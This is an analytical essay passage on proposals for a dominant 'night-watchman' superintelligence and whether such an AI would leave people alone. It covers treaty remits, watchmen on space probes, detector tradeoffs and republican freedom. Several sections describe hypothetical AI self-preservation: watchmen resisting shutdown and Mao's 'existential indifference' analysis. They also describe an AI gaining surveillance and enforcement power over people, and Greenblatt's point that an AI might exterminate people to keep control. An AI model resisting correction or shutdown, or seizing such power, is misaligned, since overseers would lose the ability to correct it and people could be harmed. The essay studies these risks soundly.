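Supporters of the fifth view say that before an AI becomes dominant, people should use their control over its training to set limits on what it may do. Its restraint would then not depend on its curiosity, kindness or interest in collecting taxes.

Their model is the night-watchman state, an idea that the American philosopher Robert Nozick popularised in the 1970s. This very small government does nothing except protect people from violence and theft, enforce contracts and defend the country. It keeps a monopoly on force, for example by breaking up private militias, because otherwise it couldn't protect anyone.

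### A watchman for countries

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies this idea to countries. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, which doesn't endorse it. The researcher later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, under almost the same name, in 2022.

The researcher expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even if the AIs do what their builders want. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could use it to cause a pandemic. If only one country has it, a rival falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than lose. A leading power, or preferably a coalition including the United States and China, would therefore build one AI to keep the peace.

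This watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and mass-casualty attacks such as the release of an engineered virus. It would also stop anyone from training a rival system, or inspect the rival closely enough to be sure it was harmless. Countries would probably resent a permanent limit on their AIs, so the watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit stronger ones. It might pay for this by earning money in the ordinary economy. But a watchman that has to stay ahead of every other AI could need a great deal of energy, and its waste heat would warm the planet as much as a paperclip factory's.

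It would protect itself as well, resisting any attempt to switch it off or change its aims except through procedures agreed in advance.

The remaining duties concern decisions people might make too early. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by the treaty, because the people who signed it didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. The researcher thinks a country claiming a large part of space now would be in the same position, so the watchman should stop any probes it sent to settle there. A reader replied that people would ignore such a claim, much as most of the world ignored the treaty dividing the new lands between Spain and Portugal. Ignoring the claim would help less if the claimant's self-copying machines had already arrived.

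The watchman would also prevent other permanent arrangements, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. It would even prevent extortion between countries. In the researcher's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

These last duties go well beyond Nozick's. The same reader objected that nearly all negotiation uses some kind of leverage, and that governments would be less willing to accept a watchman with so many extra tasks. A watchman without them would also leave people more to themselves.

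Even that watchman would have an interest in humans, because its goal would be peace between them. Its builders would be trying to make an AI that cares about a few things people do and leaves the rest alone, which is a more exact requirement than making one that simply cares or doesn't care about people.

### Agreeing on the remit

The major powers would begin by negotiating a document that lists the matters in which the watchman may intervene. They would then need to check that the AI's builders had trained it on that document and hadn't built in a hidden way to control it. The researcher thinks it is realistic to hope for about half of this, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

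An AI that was good at designing inspections wouldn't remove the need for trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which a superhuman AI sets up worldwide monitoring to prevent misaligned AIs. The AI's ideas are much better than any people have had, but carrying them out still takes time, substantial trust and political support.

The researcher suggests that China might join only if the remit made an exception for Taiwan, and regards such an exception as sad but perhaps necessary. The researcher cites the American Constitution as a precedent. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many votes each should have, but they compromised because many different compromises were better for them than no union.

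The American compromises over slavery are a less comforting precedent than they sound. They lasted about seventy years and ended in a civil war, which also ended slavery. A watchman charged with preventing large-scale violence would have prevented the war, but it would have done nothing about slavery unless its mandate included that, and the slave states would have refused to sign such a mandate.

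Another reader pointed out that a ban on war would change every later negotiation. Countries now bargain knowing that either side could fight as a last resort. Without that option, the outcome depends on what each side keeps if the talks fail. On Earth, each side could keep the property it already has, but nobody owns the asteroids or other stars, so there is no comparable starting point. The powers might have to agree how to divide space before they could agree to the watchman, although part of its appeal was that it would let them postpone such questions.

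### Interpreting and changing it

Any document will have gaps and unclear parts that somebody has to interpret. The researcher suggests a body like a court, made up of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistants. The watchman could also resolve doubts itself by following instructions, for example to simulate a particular panel of people and do what they would agree on. Or it could work out a fair bargain among the world's powers, weighted by their strength.

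A simulated panel would be quick, but the watchman would run the simulation, and people would struggle to check whether it had done so honestly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a more general form of this problem. Supervision of powerful bodies now works partly because supervisors can evaluate what they see, and because independent institutions can impose consequences. The paper considers a superintelligence with a defined role in government and finds failures that persist even under favourable assumptions about its alignment. A human court could still rule against the watchman, but it would rely on the watchman to explain the facts and obey the ruling.

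Changing the remit or retiring the watchman would take a consensus of the major powers. The researcher doesn't want the document to name them, since a country that matters today might not matter in a century, and compares a clause naming them to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great influence. A list drawn up in 1900 would have included Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, neither of which existed 25 years later. But without names, the document needs a test of what counts as a major power, and if the watchman applies that test, it chooses who may change its orders. A consensus rule also gives a veto to whichever power benefits most from the existing remit.

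Retiring the watchman would also let anybody build the rival systems it had spent years preventing. The researcher imagines a gentler ending, in which countries freely form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and it takes over the large decisions. The watchman would allow this as long as nobody was forced to join. It would hand over a safer world if the new government could do its job, but by then that government would need its own enforcement power.

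### More than one watchman

Some versions of the proposal use several systems. One system could guard against biological attacks, another against unsafe AIs, and another could negotiate between countries. Or the systems could divide the work like the branches of the American government, with one AI proposing an action, another checking whether the remit allows it, and a third carrying it out.

If the United States and China couldn't trust a single watchman AI, each might build its own. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. The researcher doesn't know how they would settle a disagreement. If China moved against Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop it while the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one. If neither could overrule the other, neither would be dominant, and the danger of war between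 AIs would return. If they always reached agreement, they would amount to a single dominant AI with two parts.

Two weaker versions would not involve a dominant AI. A watchman without an army could rely on diplomacy, or countries that didn't trust any AI this far could sign an ordinary treaty to develop AI gradually and inspect each other's training.

### What the proposal takes for granted

The researcher assumes that people have largely worked out how to train AIs they can trust. If they haven't, a watchman is a misaligned dominant AI whose builders have given it an army and told it to stop anyone from switching it off.

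One reader asked why, if alignment were solved, people shouldn't build an AI to make the world flourish instead. The best answer is that people disagree about flourishing much more than they disagree about pandemics. A mistaken idea of the good life could also do more damage if an AI were trying to bring it about everywhere. A narrow remit limits what the AI is supposed to do but not what it can do, so it reduces the harm from bad instructions but does little about an AI that doesn't follow them.

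It may also be hard to give an AI only the goals of a watchman. Another reader noted that training a model in one narrow behaviour can shift its values much more widely. A watchman would then probably have opinions about many things outside its remit, and governments would have reason to doubt its neutrality. This reader therefore favoured dividing the work between systems.

### A watchman on every probe

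The design problems become harder if people settle other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) recommends that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent watchman.

On this view, restraint has to be built in because distances in space are so large. If one galaxy's inhabitants conquered another, their neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and would probably rather strengthen their own defences than send an army. Forethought cites a historical estimate that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so even a colony there would be far beyond that limit. Any enforcement would have to be on the spot and prevent the offence, because punishment would come too late.

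Forethought is concerned about three offences that colonists might commit. They might race each other to seize resources and waste much of them in the process. They might create suffering on an enormous scale. Or they might destroy everyone else, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but Forethought cites one estimate of about a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it deliberately.

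The watchman in each colony would remain stronger than the colonists. It would monitor their industry, check what they did with large computers, and let no dangerous probe leave without a copy of the watchman. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves however they liked. They could also ask the watchman to enforce their contracts with other stars. Without this, a person on Earth who pays someone in the Andromeda galaxy for a service might wait two million years to discover they had been cheated. Forethought is less sure whether the watchman should collect taxes for shared projects.

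Built-in restraint would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, should be far below one. If there are *N* watchmen and each has a chance *p* of ever failing, the expected number of failures is *Np*. With one watchman for each of the 10²¹ stars that, as a round figure, an AI could reach, *p* would have to be far below one in 10²¹. If each watchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, the expected number of failures would still be a billion.

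Backups and error correction could make accidental breakdowns very rare, but they don't help if the design itself is wrong. If every colony has the same watchman, they all share any flaw in it. Using several designs avoids this but makes it more likely that at least one is bad. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw and guards an equal share of the colonies.

| Number of designs | Chance that all colonies are unprotected | Chance that some colonies are unprotected |
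|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | one in 10²⁰ | 9.6% |

On average, 1% of colonies are unprotected whether they all use one design or are split among ten. If a rogue colony can harm only its own inhabitants, ten designs are better because a disaster almost certainly won't reach everyone. But if one rogue colony can destroy the universe, using ten designs makes that destruction almost ten times as likely.

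Three different watchmen in every colony, with at least two required to agree before acting, might do better. The chance that two or more of the three designs would be flawed is only about 0.03%. But this works only if no watchman can overpower the other two. Designs from the same laboratory might also share mistakes, and all three would enforce the same rules.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

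Badly written rules could be as serious a problem as a flaw in the superintelligence itself. Forethought warns that a broad code, if it is hard to change, could prevent moral and social progress. For example, a ban on large numbers of digital minds might prevent suffering now but later stop people from living as uploads. If the code is too narrow, people will find ways around it. A ban on torture that covered only animals with bodies would still allow the torture of digital minds.

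The idea of putting a watchman on each probe appears briefly in a supplement to AI 2040, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* welcomed the supplement's acknowledgment that defining torture and slavery exactly might take advanced AI. Another thought a rule against brainwashing would be even harder to define. Believers could ask their AIs to keep them faithful, and others might do the same to prove their own devotion. A colony of such people could hold its descendants to one creed without breaking a ban on slavery or torture, and the watchman would protect the colony from anyone who wanted to interfere.

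If the code were easy to change, people could correct its mistakes, but someone could also seize control of it. Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on new prohibitions, which the watchmen in every star system would then adopt. It leaves open who would have a vote. Anyone who could forge the result would control every colony that received it. Eventually the expansion of the universe would put distant colonies beyond the reach of any message, and their watchmen would go on enforcing the last version of the code they had received.

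Forethought proposes fixing this with a time limit. Once people had settled every star they could reach, and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, the watchmen could switch themselves off. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and most of the people who will ever live might be born after that point. But nothing would then prevent a cruel civilisation from torturing its own inhabitants.

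A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather learn the likely failures in our own solar system, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold and seeing what happens before the next increase. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as people use now, so energy use could grow tenfold thirteen times before anyone needed another star. But these trials would teach us little about colonies that can't be reached for centuries.

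Forethought doesn't think any government should have this kind of power today, because surveillance that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AIs that provably stay within a precise remit, and says of such power that, without guarantees this strong, "we would probably oppose it". That condition is demanding, because proving that a program follows a rule as written doesn't show that the rule covers what its writers meant by torture.

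### An AI with no wish to continue

An AI watchman has to protect itself, and self-protection is one reason people fear superintelligence. In *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) argues for removing the wish to survive instead of restraining it. Mao's template is the state of mind of suicidal people, in which their own future no longer guides what they do, but without the suffering that causes it.

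The formal definition compares two states of the world, *s* and *s*′, that differ only in whether the AI is running. *U* is how much the AI values a state and *G* is how far that state achieves its final goal. The AI is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′).

In other words, it values its own existence only for what it adds to the goal.

A watchman whose goal is peace would still have reason to resist being switched off, even if it were existentially indifferent, meaning that it placed no value on its own survival. Suppose the world scores 100 for peace while the watchman is running and 20 without it. An indifferent watchman prefers to stay on by 80 points, and one that also values its own survival at 10 points prefers it by 90. Both would resist. The argument from instrumental convergence does not require an AI to value survival for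 its own sake. Mao accepts that an indifferent AI "may resist" a shutdown it considers unjustified, because its goal would suffer.

The two watchmen differ when people offer a replacement. If the successor would keep the peace equally well, the indifferent watchman loses nothing and allows the change, while the other still has a reason, worth 10 points, to prevent it. Indifference could therefore make a flawed watchman much easier to correct, as long as it agreed that the new version was at least as good. It might judge a version with a different remit to be worse.

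Mao would go further and prohibit the AI from taking its own existence into account when it plans. Mao writes that the central open problem is whether this prohibition would survive as the AI improved itself. A clever system might get round it by protecting its "operational integrity" instead. But if the prohibition held, it could stop a watchman from protecting itself. An invader's obvious first move would be to bomb the watchman's computers, and a watchman that couldn't plan for this wouldn't keep the peace for long. Another system could guard the computers, but then that system would have to be hard to switch off.

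Mao also trained a small language model on 500 texts about accepting an end, after which it referred less to the future and to its own goals when describing itself. This is evidence about the model's language and, as Mao acknowledges, a model could learn to speak calmly about being replaced while still preferring not to be.

The agreed shutdown procedure in the night-watchman proposal avoids a helpless watchman, but the watchman has to judge whether people have followed it.

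### Humility instead of a list

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would build in a general attitude rather than a list of permitted interventions. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but thinks designers could reduce the risk by making the system humble, cautious and multilateral.

A humble AI would take seriously the possibility that it was wrong, even when arguing with people who know much less. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a professor who could out-argue any undergraduate about Kant but still allows that a student may be right about a passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

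Caution means avoiding disruption, trying small steps and waiting to see how others react. Schwitzgebel worries about agents that do whatever they calculate to be best. Even if 99 people in 100 think an action is a mistake, it will happen if the remaining one favors it and can act alone. Before acting, a multilateral AI would seek the approval of others, including humans and differently designed AIs, and would give them both sides of the argument instead of manipulating them.

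An AI that hesitates before any large and disruptive step avoids a weakness of written rules, because its builders don't need to have foreseen that particular step. But hesitation is dangerous in a watchman, which may have only minutes to stop a missile. A dominant AI also has no equals to consult unless it lets some exist, and it could ignore humans who refused their approval. It would have to be humble enough to accept refusals that nobody could enforce. A watchman could combine the two approaches by acting quickly in a few listed emergencies and being humble about everything else.

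Schwitzgebel gives two precedents. Edmund Burke, reacting to the French Revolution, argued that existing institutions had proved themselves over time and that sudden change could make matters far worse. The ancient Daoists, as Schwitzgebel reads them, valued the patterns of the world for their own sake and preferred to let things be. A Daoist superintelligence might regard humans as a nature lover regards wild animals, and not interfere in their lives for its own benefit or theirs, even when those lives are painful.

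Of all the designs, this comes closest to an AI that leaves people alone. It would also presumably let many of them die in a war that a night-watchman would prevent. A commenter warned that it might still interfere, since its wish to preserve natural beauty could lead it to override what people wanted or secretly manipulate them. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Similarly, someone who loves a forest for its wildness may still fence it and cull the deer when there are too many.

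## Whether occasional intervention stays occasional

A night-watchman AI and a disinterested AI would both have to stop people from building a rival system. Even if they rarely had to intervene, they might have to watch all the time, just as a lifeguard watches the water all day but rarely goes in.

### What the AI would have to watch

A rival superintelligence could copy itself, hide or fight once it was running, so the AI would want to stop it while people were still building it. At that stage the rival would be a hall full of chips that looked much like a weather-forecasting centre from outside, so the AI would need to know where the large computers were and what people were doing with them. It would also need to follow research, including unpublished research, because somebody might discover how to train a superintelligence on far fewer chips. And it would need to watch industry, since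 a small factory could make enough chips for a hidden computer over several years.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance". It expects that the watchman would spot an invasion easily and that finding people making an engineered virus would be a little harder. A reader with a similar design argued that the powers that set up the watchman would all be tempted to evade it and race for dominance themselves, so it would have to monitor every one of them constantly, along with everybody else. The reader doubted that this would be stable for long.

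The same reader suggested making the surveillance more bearable by using an inspector that enforced a single ban and never passed on anything else it saw. Police need a good reason to search a house partly because they enforce so many laws and might find evidence of something they weren't looking for, so an inspector with this limit could look more widely. Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, but people could wipe an AI inspector's memory and keep only its report on the banned subject. Another reader answered that nobody should trust a promise to search only for biological weapons, and that once such searches were normal, somebody would use them for other purposes. Laboratories could agree to inspect each other instead, but that wouldn't help much if the weapon were easy to make at home.

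Even a disinterested AI, with no use for gossip and no wish to embarrass anyone, might keep everything it recorded in case an innocent purchase turned out to matter ten years later.

### Guarding people instead of killing them

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects killing people to be easier than monitoring them because they would keep trying to subvert the monitoring. He asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. The commenter who proposed several superintelligent police for each human replied that the police would be more copies of security systems the AI already used everywhere else, and that they could also do other work, such as running the place where the humans lived.

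This might take little energy. Suppose, for illustration, that every person had ten guards and each guard used a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, which is four times what humanity uses now but only about a five-trillionth of what the Sun gives off. By Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat, it would warm the Earth by about 0.05 degrees.

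The commenter is probably right about the energy. But Soares's point about subversion amounts to a doubt that an AI could get reliable enforcement power over people hiding from it. An AI without that power wouldn't yet be dominant. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that such an AI might improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people.

If the guards worked, people would survive under closer surveillance than anyone has ever experienced. The guards might then go decades without touching anybody, and an observer who counted only interventions would conclude that the AI was leaving people alone.

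### False alarms

How often the AI intervenes also depends on how well it can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people start a million projects a year that could conceivably lead to a rival system, and that ten of them really would. If the AI detects 99% of the dangerous projects, wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and stops every project it flags, it will stop about ten dangerous projects and 1,000 harmless ones a year. About 99% of the projects it stops will be harmless.

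A more sensitive detector recognises 99.99% of the dangerous projects but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It stops about 10,000 harmless projects a year, or 27 a day.

| Policy | How often a dangerous project gets through | Harmless projects stopped each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | once in 10 years | about 1,000 |
| Suspicious detector | once in 1,000 years | about 10,000 |
| Ban on all such projects | never | about 1,000,000 |

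Let *M* be the AI's loss from one miss and *F* its loss from one false alarm. Switching from the cautious detector to the suspicious one adds about 9,000 false alarms a year and prevents 0.099 misses, so the AI gains by switching if

0.099*M* > 9,000*F*,

or if a miss is more than about 91,000 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same reasoning, a complete ban is better than the suspicious detector if a miss is more than about 990 million times as bad.

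A disinterested AI could easily exceed those ratios, even though they sound enormous. It might lose everything it has and would ever have from a single miss. It would lose only a few minutes of some machine's time from a false alarm, because the researchers bear the rest of the loss and the AI gives that no weight. An AI that cared slightly about people would count some of their loss, though perhaps not enough to change the answer.

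The AI could inspect each flagged project more closely before deciding whether to stop it. If this inspection wrongly condemned only one in a thousand of the suspicious detector's 10,000 false alarms, the AI would stop ten harmless projects a year. The inspection would also have to recognise nearly every dangerous project, or the AI would lose the extra safety it got from the suspicious detector. That might require reading the engineers' messages and listening to their meetings. Closer surveillance can therefore reduce how often an AI intervenes, while an AI that respected people's privacy might have to stop more of their work.

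A superintelligence might have a far better detector than either of these. If it wrongly flagged one harmless project in a million, it would stop about one a year. But people who wanted to build a rival would try to make their project look harmless, and as they got better at this, a larger number of harmless projects would resemble theirs.

### How the remit grows

Intervention could also become more common if the list of things the AI prevents gets longer. The reader who proposed the forgetful inspector started with a guardian that would act only to prevent other self-improving AIs. It then seemed necessary to prevent engineered viruses too, because they could also wipe out humanity. So the reader widened the category to "self-replicating weapons", which would also cover tiny self-copying machines if anyone invented them. Each addition is sensible, but the reader thought adding general peacekeeping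 would make the list much harder to define.

Another reader of the night-watchman proposal showed why with several awkward cases. China might send police to Taiwan to arrest people, instead of sending an army. The watchman would in effect be ruling that Taiwan is a separate country if it stopped them, or that Taiwan is part of China if it let them land. An explicit exception for Taiwan in the watchman's remit would not cover other disputed territories.

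Suppose a government started killing an ethnic group in one region, and the group tried to secede. The proposal tells the watchman to prevent genocide, so it would presumably protect the group. But keeping the army out of the region would create something like a border, and the watchman would then have to decide who governed inside it. Suppose instead that the government was brutally oppressive without committing genocide, and a neighbouring country wanted to send troops to help. The watchman would have to stop the rescuers as invaders, or judge their cause good enough to let them through.

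A watchman that prevents other people from using force can't easily stay out of these disputes, because doing nothing also settles them. When the United Nations fails to act against an oppressive government, somebody else may still step in. If the watchman doesn't act and won't let anyone else use force, the government wins.

Some harms don't involve force. One reader imagined an American or Chinese superintelligence whose task was to disrupt the other country's culture. To prevent this, the watchman would need a rule for distinguishing propaganda from legitimate influence. An American television series that makes Chinese viewers dislike their government might be either. The proposal also bans extortion, so the watchman would have to decide whether threatening a tariff in trade talks was extortion or ordinary bargaining.

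If the watchman refused to act in any doubtful case, governments would learn to attack each other in doubtful ways, by sending police officers instead of soldiers. People would then have good reason to ask the watchman to intervene in more kinds of cases. One reader who liked the proposal's aim still found it hard to believe that an AI could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

A disinterested AI wouldn't care who governed Taiwan, but the list of things it intervened in could still grow as it traced the danger of a rival system back to its causes. Two countries in an arms race would have strong reasons to hide AI projects in bunkers, and the AI might find it easier to end the arms race than to search for the bunkers. If a candidate then promised to restart the race, the AI might take an interest in the election, and so intervene in politics without having acquired any goal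 about people.

### Why intervention might become rarer

Intervention could instead become rarer if people knew exactly what the AI would stop and were sure that it could. Under the night-watchman proposal, a warning should usually be enough, because a government has no reason to invade if it knows the invasion will fail.

Suppose a government would gain *G* from a successful invasion and lose *L* from a failed one, and the watchman has a probability *p* of stopping it. The government does better not to invade if

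*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

If the watchman stops half of all invasions, deterring them requires that an invader lose more from a failed invasion than it would gain from a successful one. If the watchman stops 99%, the loss only has to be more than one ninety-ninth of the gain. So a watchman that almost never fails doesn't need to punish anyone harshly. Destroying the invader's tanks would usually be enough, and after a few attempts the invader might have none left.

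One reader compared the proposal to the United States policing the world while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader thought an AI might do this better if it could judge impartially and wouldn't use its surveillance for anything else, but doubted that it would add much to countries' ability to commit themselves. Countries could already agree to attack anyone who broke a certain rule, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they mostly don't because they can't agree on the rule. Powerful countries have also rarely accepted the decisions of impartial human judges.

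If a watchman could disable an army without hurting anybody, its threats would be much easier to believe than nuclear threats. A country that retaliates with nuclear weapons risks its own destruction, so others may doubt that it would do it, but the watchman would have no such reason to hesitate.

Clear rules would help most where the AI could state them in numbers. For example, it might forbid anyone to connect more than a certain number of chips. People who didn't want trouble would stay below the limit, leaving the AI fewer suspicious projects to investigate. The limit would have to fall if researchers found ways to train powerful systems with fewer chips, but people could still look up the new figure. A sceptical reader of the proposal doubted that simple, unambiguous rules could describe international politics without leaving loopholes. This objection is stronger against a ban on aggression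 than against a limit on chips, so deterrence seems most likely to keep intervention rare if the AI's remit is narrow.

### When people stop trying

Few interventions could also be a bad sign. Suppose the AI stops 10,000 harmless projects in its first year. Researchers notice which subjects it interferes with and move to others. Universities stop teaching those subjects because few students want to spend six years training for work the AI might stop. Ten years later, the AI stops only 300 projects a year. By that measure it has become much less intrusive, but people may have abandoned 50,000 projects a year that it would have allowed.

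A newspaper censor has a similar effect. After a while he crosses out very little, because the journalists know what he would cross out and don't write it. To find out how much he has changed the newspaper, one would have to ask them what they would have written without him. The next generation of journalists, having grown up with the censor, might not know.

Uncertainty makes this worse. People who know the limit on chips can work right up to it, but those who have only seen some laboratories close have to guess, and cautious people will guess low. A disinterested AI would have a reason to publish its rules if that saved it work. But it might prefer to keep people guessing if it was safer when they stayed well clear of its limits.

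### Living at the AI's discretion

Even if the AI never intervened and people never held back, some philosophers would say that people weren't free. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this argument about superintelligences that are kind to people. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that once computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets, since even a dog that is free to roam the house can do so only as long as its owner allows.

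His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it without reference to the interests or opinions of the people it affects. A master who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because he is able to interfere in this way.

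Not all power counts as domination on this view. A democratic government taxes its citizens and imprisons some of them, but they can contest its decisions, and it has to answer them. Sparrow says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it consulted them about everything, it would do so only because it chose to.

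A disinterested AI fits Pettit's definition even better than the friendly AI Sparrow has in mind. It has no goals about people, so it would decide whether to interfere without considering their interests. The same disinterest that might lead it to leave people alone therefore makes its power arbitrary.

Sparrow also describes how living like this would affect people. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People couldn't meet a superintelligence as equals, and they would have a strong incentive to pander to it, much as cats and dogs try to please the people who feed them. They would also struggle to plan while worrying about how it would react. These effects might fade if nobody had seen the AI act for two hundred years. Sparrow's more basic claim doesn't depend on them, since people who had forgotten about the AI would still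 be living as they did only because it allowed them to.

Many people would reject that claim. If freedom only means that nobody stops you from doing what you want, which philosophers call negative liberty, then people under an inactive AI are completely free. Sparrow suspects that this idea suits many of those who write about friendly AI, because the organisations that fund them already have so much power over other people. That might explain why they believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

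A more practical objection is that people already live at the mercy of others. A small country next to a large, aggressive one survives largely because its neighbour chooses not to invade. A night-watchman would remove that danger and replace many possible masters with one. Republicans accept a similar exchange when they let a state protect citizens from one another, but only if the citizens can control the state. Sparrow thinks people could not control a superintelligence in this way. He accepts that people should perhaps agree to the exchange in some circumstances, but wants them to see it as a threat, and thinks the danger is a reason to reconsider whether to research AI at all.

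### Disempowerment without coercion

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, is less troubled by the AI's power itself. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he says humanity will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe's resources if AIs care about it even slightly, and that people could live very well within that share. He argues that superintelligent AIs would have no practical use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. With a large enough advantage, the AIs could also protect themselves from anything people did, using only a fraction of the resources they had allotted to humanity.

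Nesov argues that a world shaped by a superintelligence doesn't have to be coercive, because the superintelligence could have non-coercion as one of its aims. It might let people keep their autonomy because they already existed, even if it could make something better from the same matter. He compares this to physics, which governs everything people do in the smallest detail, though people don't generally think it forces their decisions on them.

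The comparison works only if the AI is as predictable as physics. Gravity has no exceptions and doesn't change, so engineers can learn its rules once and build bridges for centuries. An AI that could revise its rules whenever it liked would be more like a king, whose subjects have to consider his mood as well as his laws. Nesov's point is still useful because it shows that control over the surroundings in which people choose isn't always control over their choices. Sparrow could accept this and still ask who decides what the surroundings will be.

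Nesov regretted the limit on resources. People can do only so much computing with a fixed amount of matter, so nobody in a humanity with a small share could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as stars burn out and matter perhaps decays, the share would shrink further and limit how long people and civilisations could last. The AIs could fix almost any other problem for people without giving up much, but fixing this one would take matter and energy they want for themselves.

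One commenter thought this outcome would need a very fragile balance, because humanity would die out if the AIs valued it a little less, and they would give it some real power if they valued it a little more. The balance may be less fragile. Many people would pay a little to protect elephants without wanting to give them a vote, and they can care about elephants much more or much less and still hold this attitude.

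Nesov also uses "humanity" broadly. He accepts that a very stingy superintelligence might let everyone alive today die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He would count this as preserving the future of humanity, but it would hardly be leaving today's humans alone.

Sparrow and Nesov disagree about what would be wrong with life under a superintelligence, but both oppose rushing to build one. Nesov thinks humanity might do much better by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years or more, than by accepting its small share within ten years.

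### What would count as a real limit

Limits that the AI merely chooses to follow don't answer Sparrow's objection. It could publish its rules, explain every intervention and hear appeals, which would help people plan their lives. But if it could stop hearing appeals at any time, people would still depend on its willingness to continue.

To meet Pettit's standard, a limit would have to let people find out when the AI had exceeded its remit, and then stop it or undo what it had done. The AI would also have to be unable to remove the limit. A human committee with an off switch would qualify if the switch worked and the committee didn't rely on the AI for information about what was happening, but an AI that the committee could switch off wouldn't be dominant.

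The same goes for limits that other AIs enforce. One reader of the night-watchman proposal suggested giving several watchmen their own territories and letting people move freely between them. Someone who disliked one watchman's rules could live under another's, so a watchman that wanted to keep its people would have a reason to be reasonable. This would limit the watchmen as long as none could conquer the others or close its borders. Again, though, none of them would dominate the whole world.

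The only limit on a dominant AI would be one inside the AI. Sparrow considers a system designed so that it can never want to act against humanity's interests. He argues that being certain it never will want to isn't enough, because it would still be able to act against those interests if it did want to. He isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as a genuine agent, and he doubts that people could impose them on a superintelligence. If its builders had been mistaken about people's interests, fixing its desires would also make that mistake permanent, and people would have no way to correct it.

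A narrower limit might be easier to build. People might be able to make an AI that could remember only evidence of a rival system, or one that could cut the power to a computer but had no weapons. Such an AI couldn't do many of the things people fear. However, a superintelligence could probably get what its builders had left out, for example by persuading someone to supply it. The limit would hold only if people could keep checking what the AI had acquired and were strong enough to take it away.

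## Whether restraint would last

Suppose a dominant AI leaves people alone today, but each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that this restraint ends for good. The chance of its lasting *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for a thousand years and under 0.01% for ten thousand. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one, but with any constant yearly chance above zero, the probability that restraint lasts falls toward zero over time. If the yearly chance were ten times smaller, the decline would take about ten times as long.

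If the yearly chance instead halves every century, the first century adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to the total risk, the second adds 0.05, the third 0.025, and the sum never exceeds 0.2. The chance of survival then levels off near *e*^−0.2, or 82%.

The yearly risk of failure also has to fall fast enough for the arrangement to last. In the last column of this table, the risk falls to half its first-century level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. The arrangement still fails eventually, even though the risk keeps falling forever.

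| Years | Constant risk | Risk halves every century | Risk falls to a half, a third, a quarter… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 82% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 82% | 38% |

All three columns are the same for the first hundred years, so people living under the arrangement during that time couldn't tell from experience which one applied to them. The starting level matters too. If the yearly chance began at 1% and halved every century, survival would level off at about 13%.

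One reason to expect the risk to fall is that a ruler who is safe for now can use the time to become safer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for ten years, and use that time to make themselves very likely to keep it for another 20, then 40. The risk may still fall too slowly for them to keep power indefinitely. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, the leaders have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which takes about 10,000 years, and a 36% chance of completing twenty. For the total risk of losing power to level off, each stage has to be safer than the last as well as longer.

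### Why an AI would keep its goals

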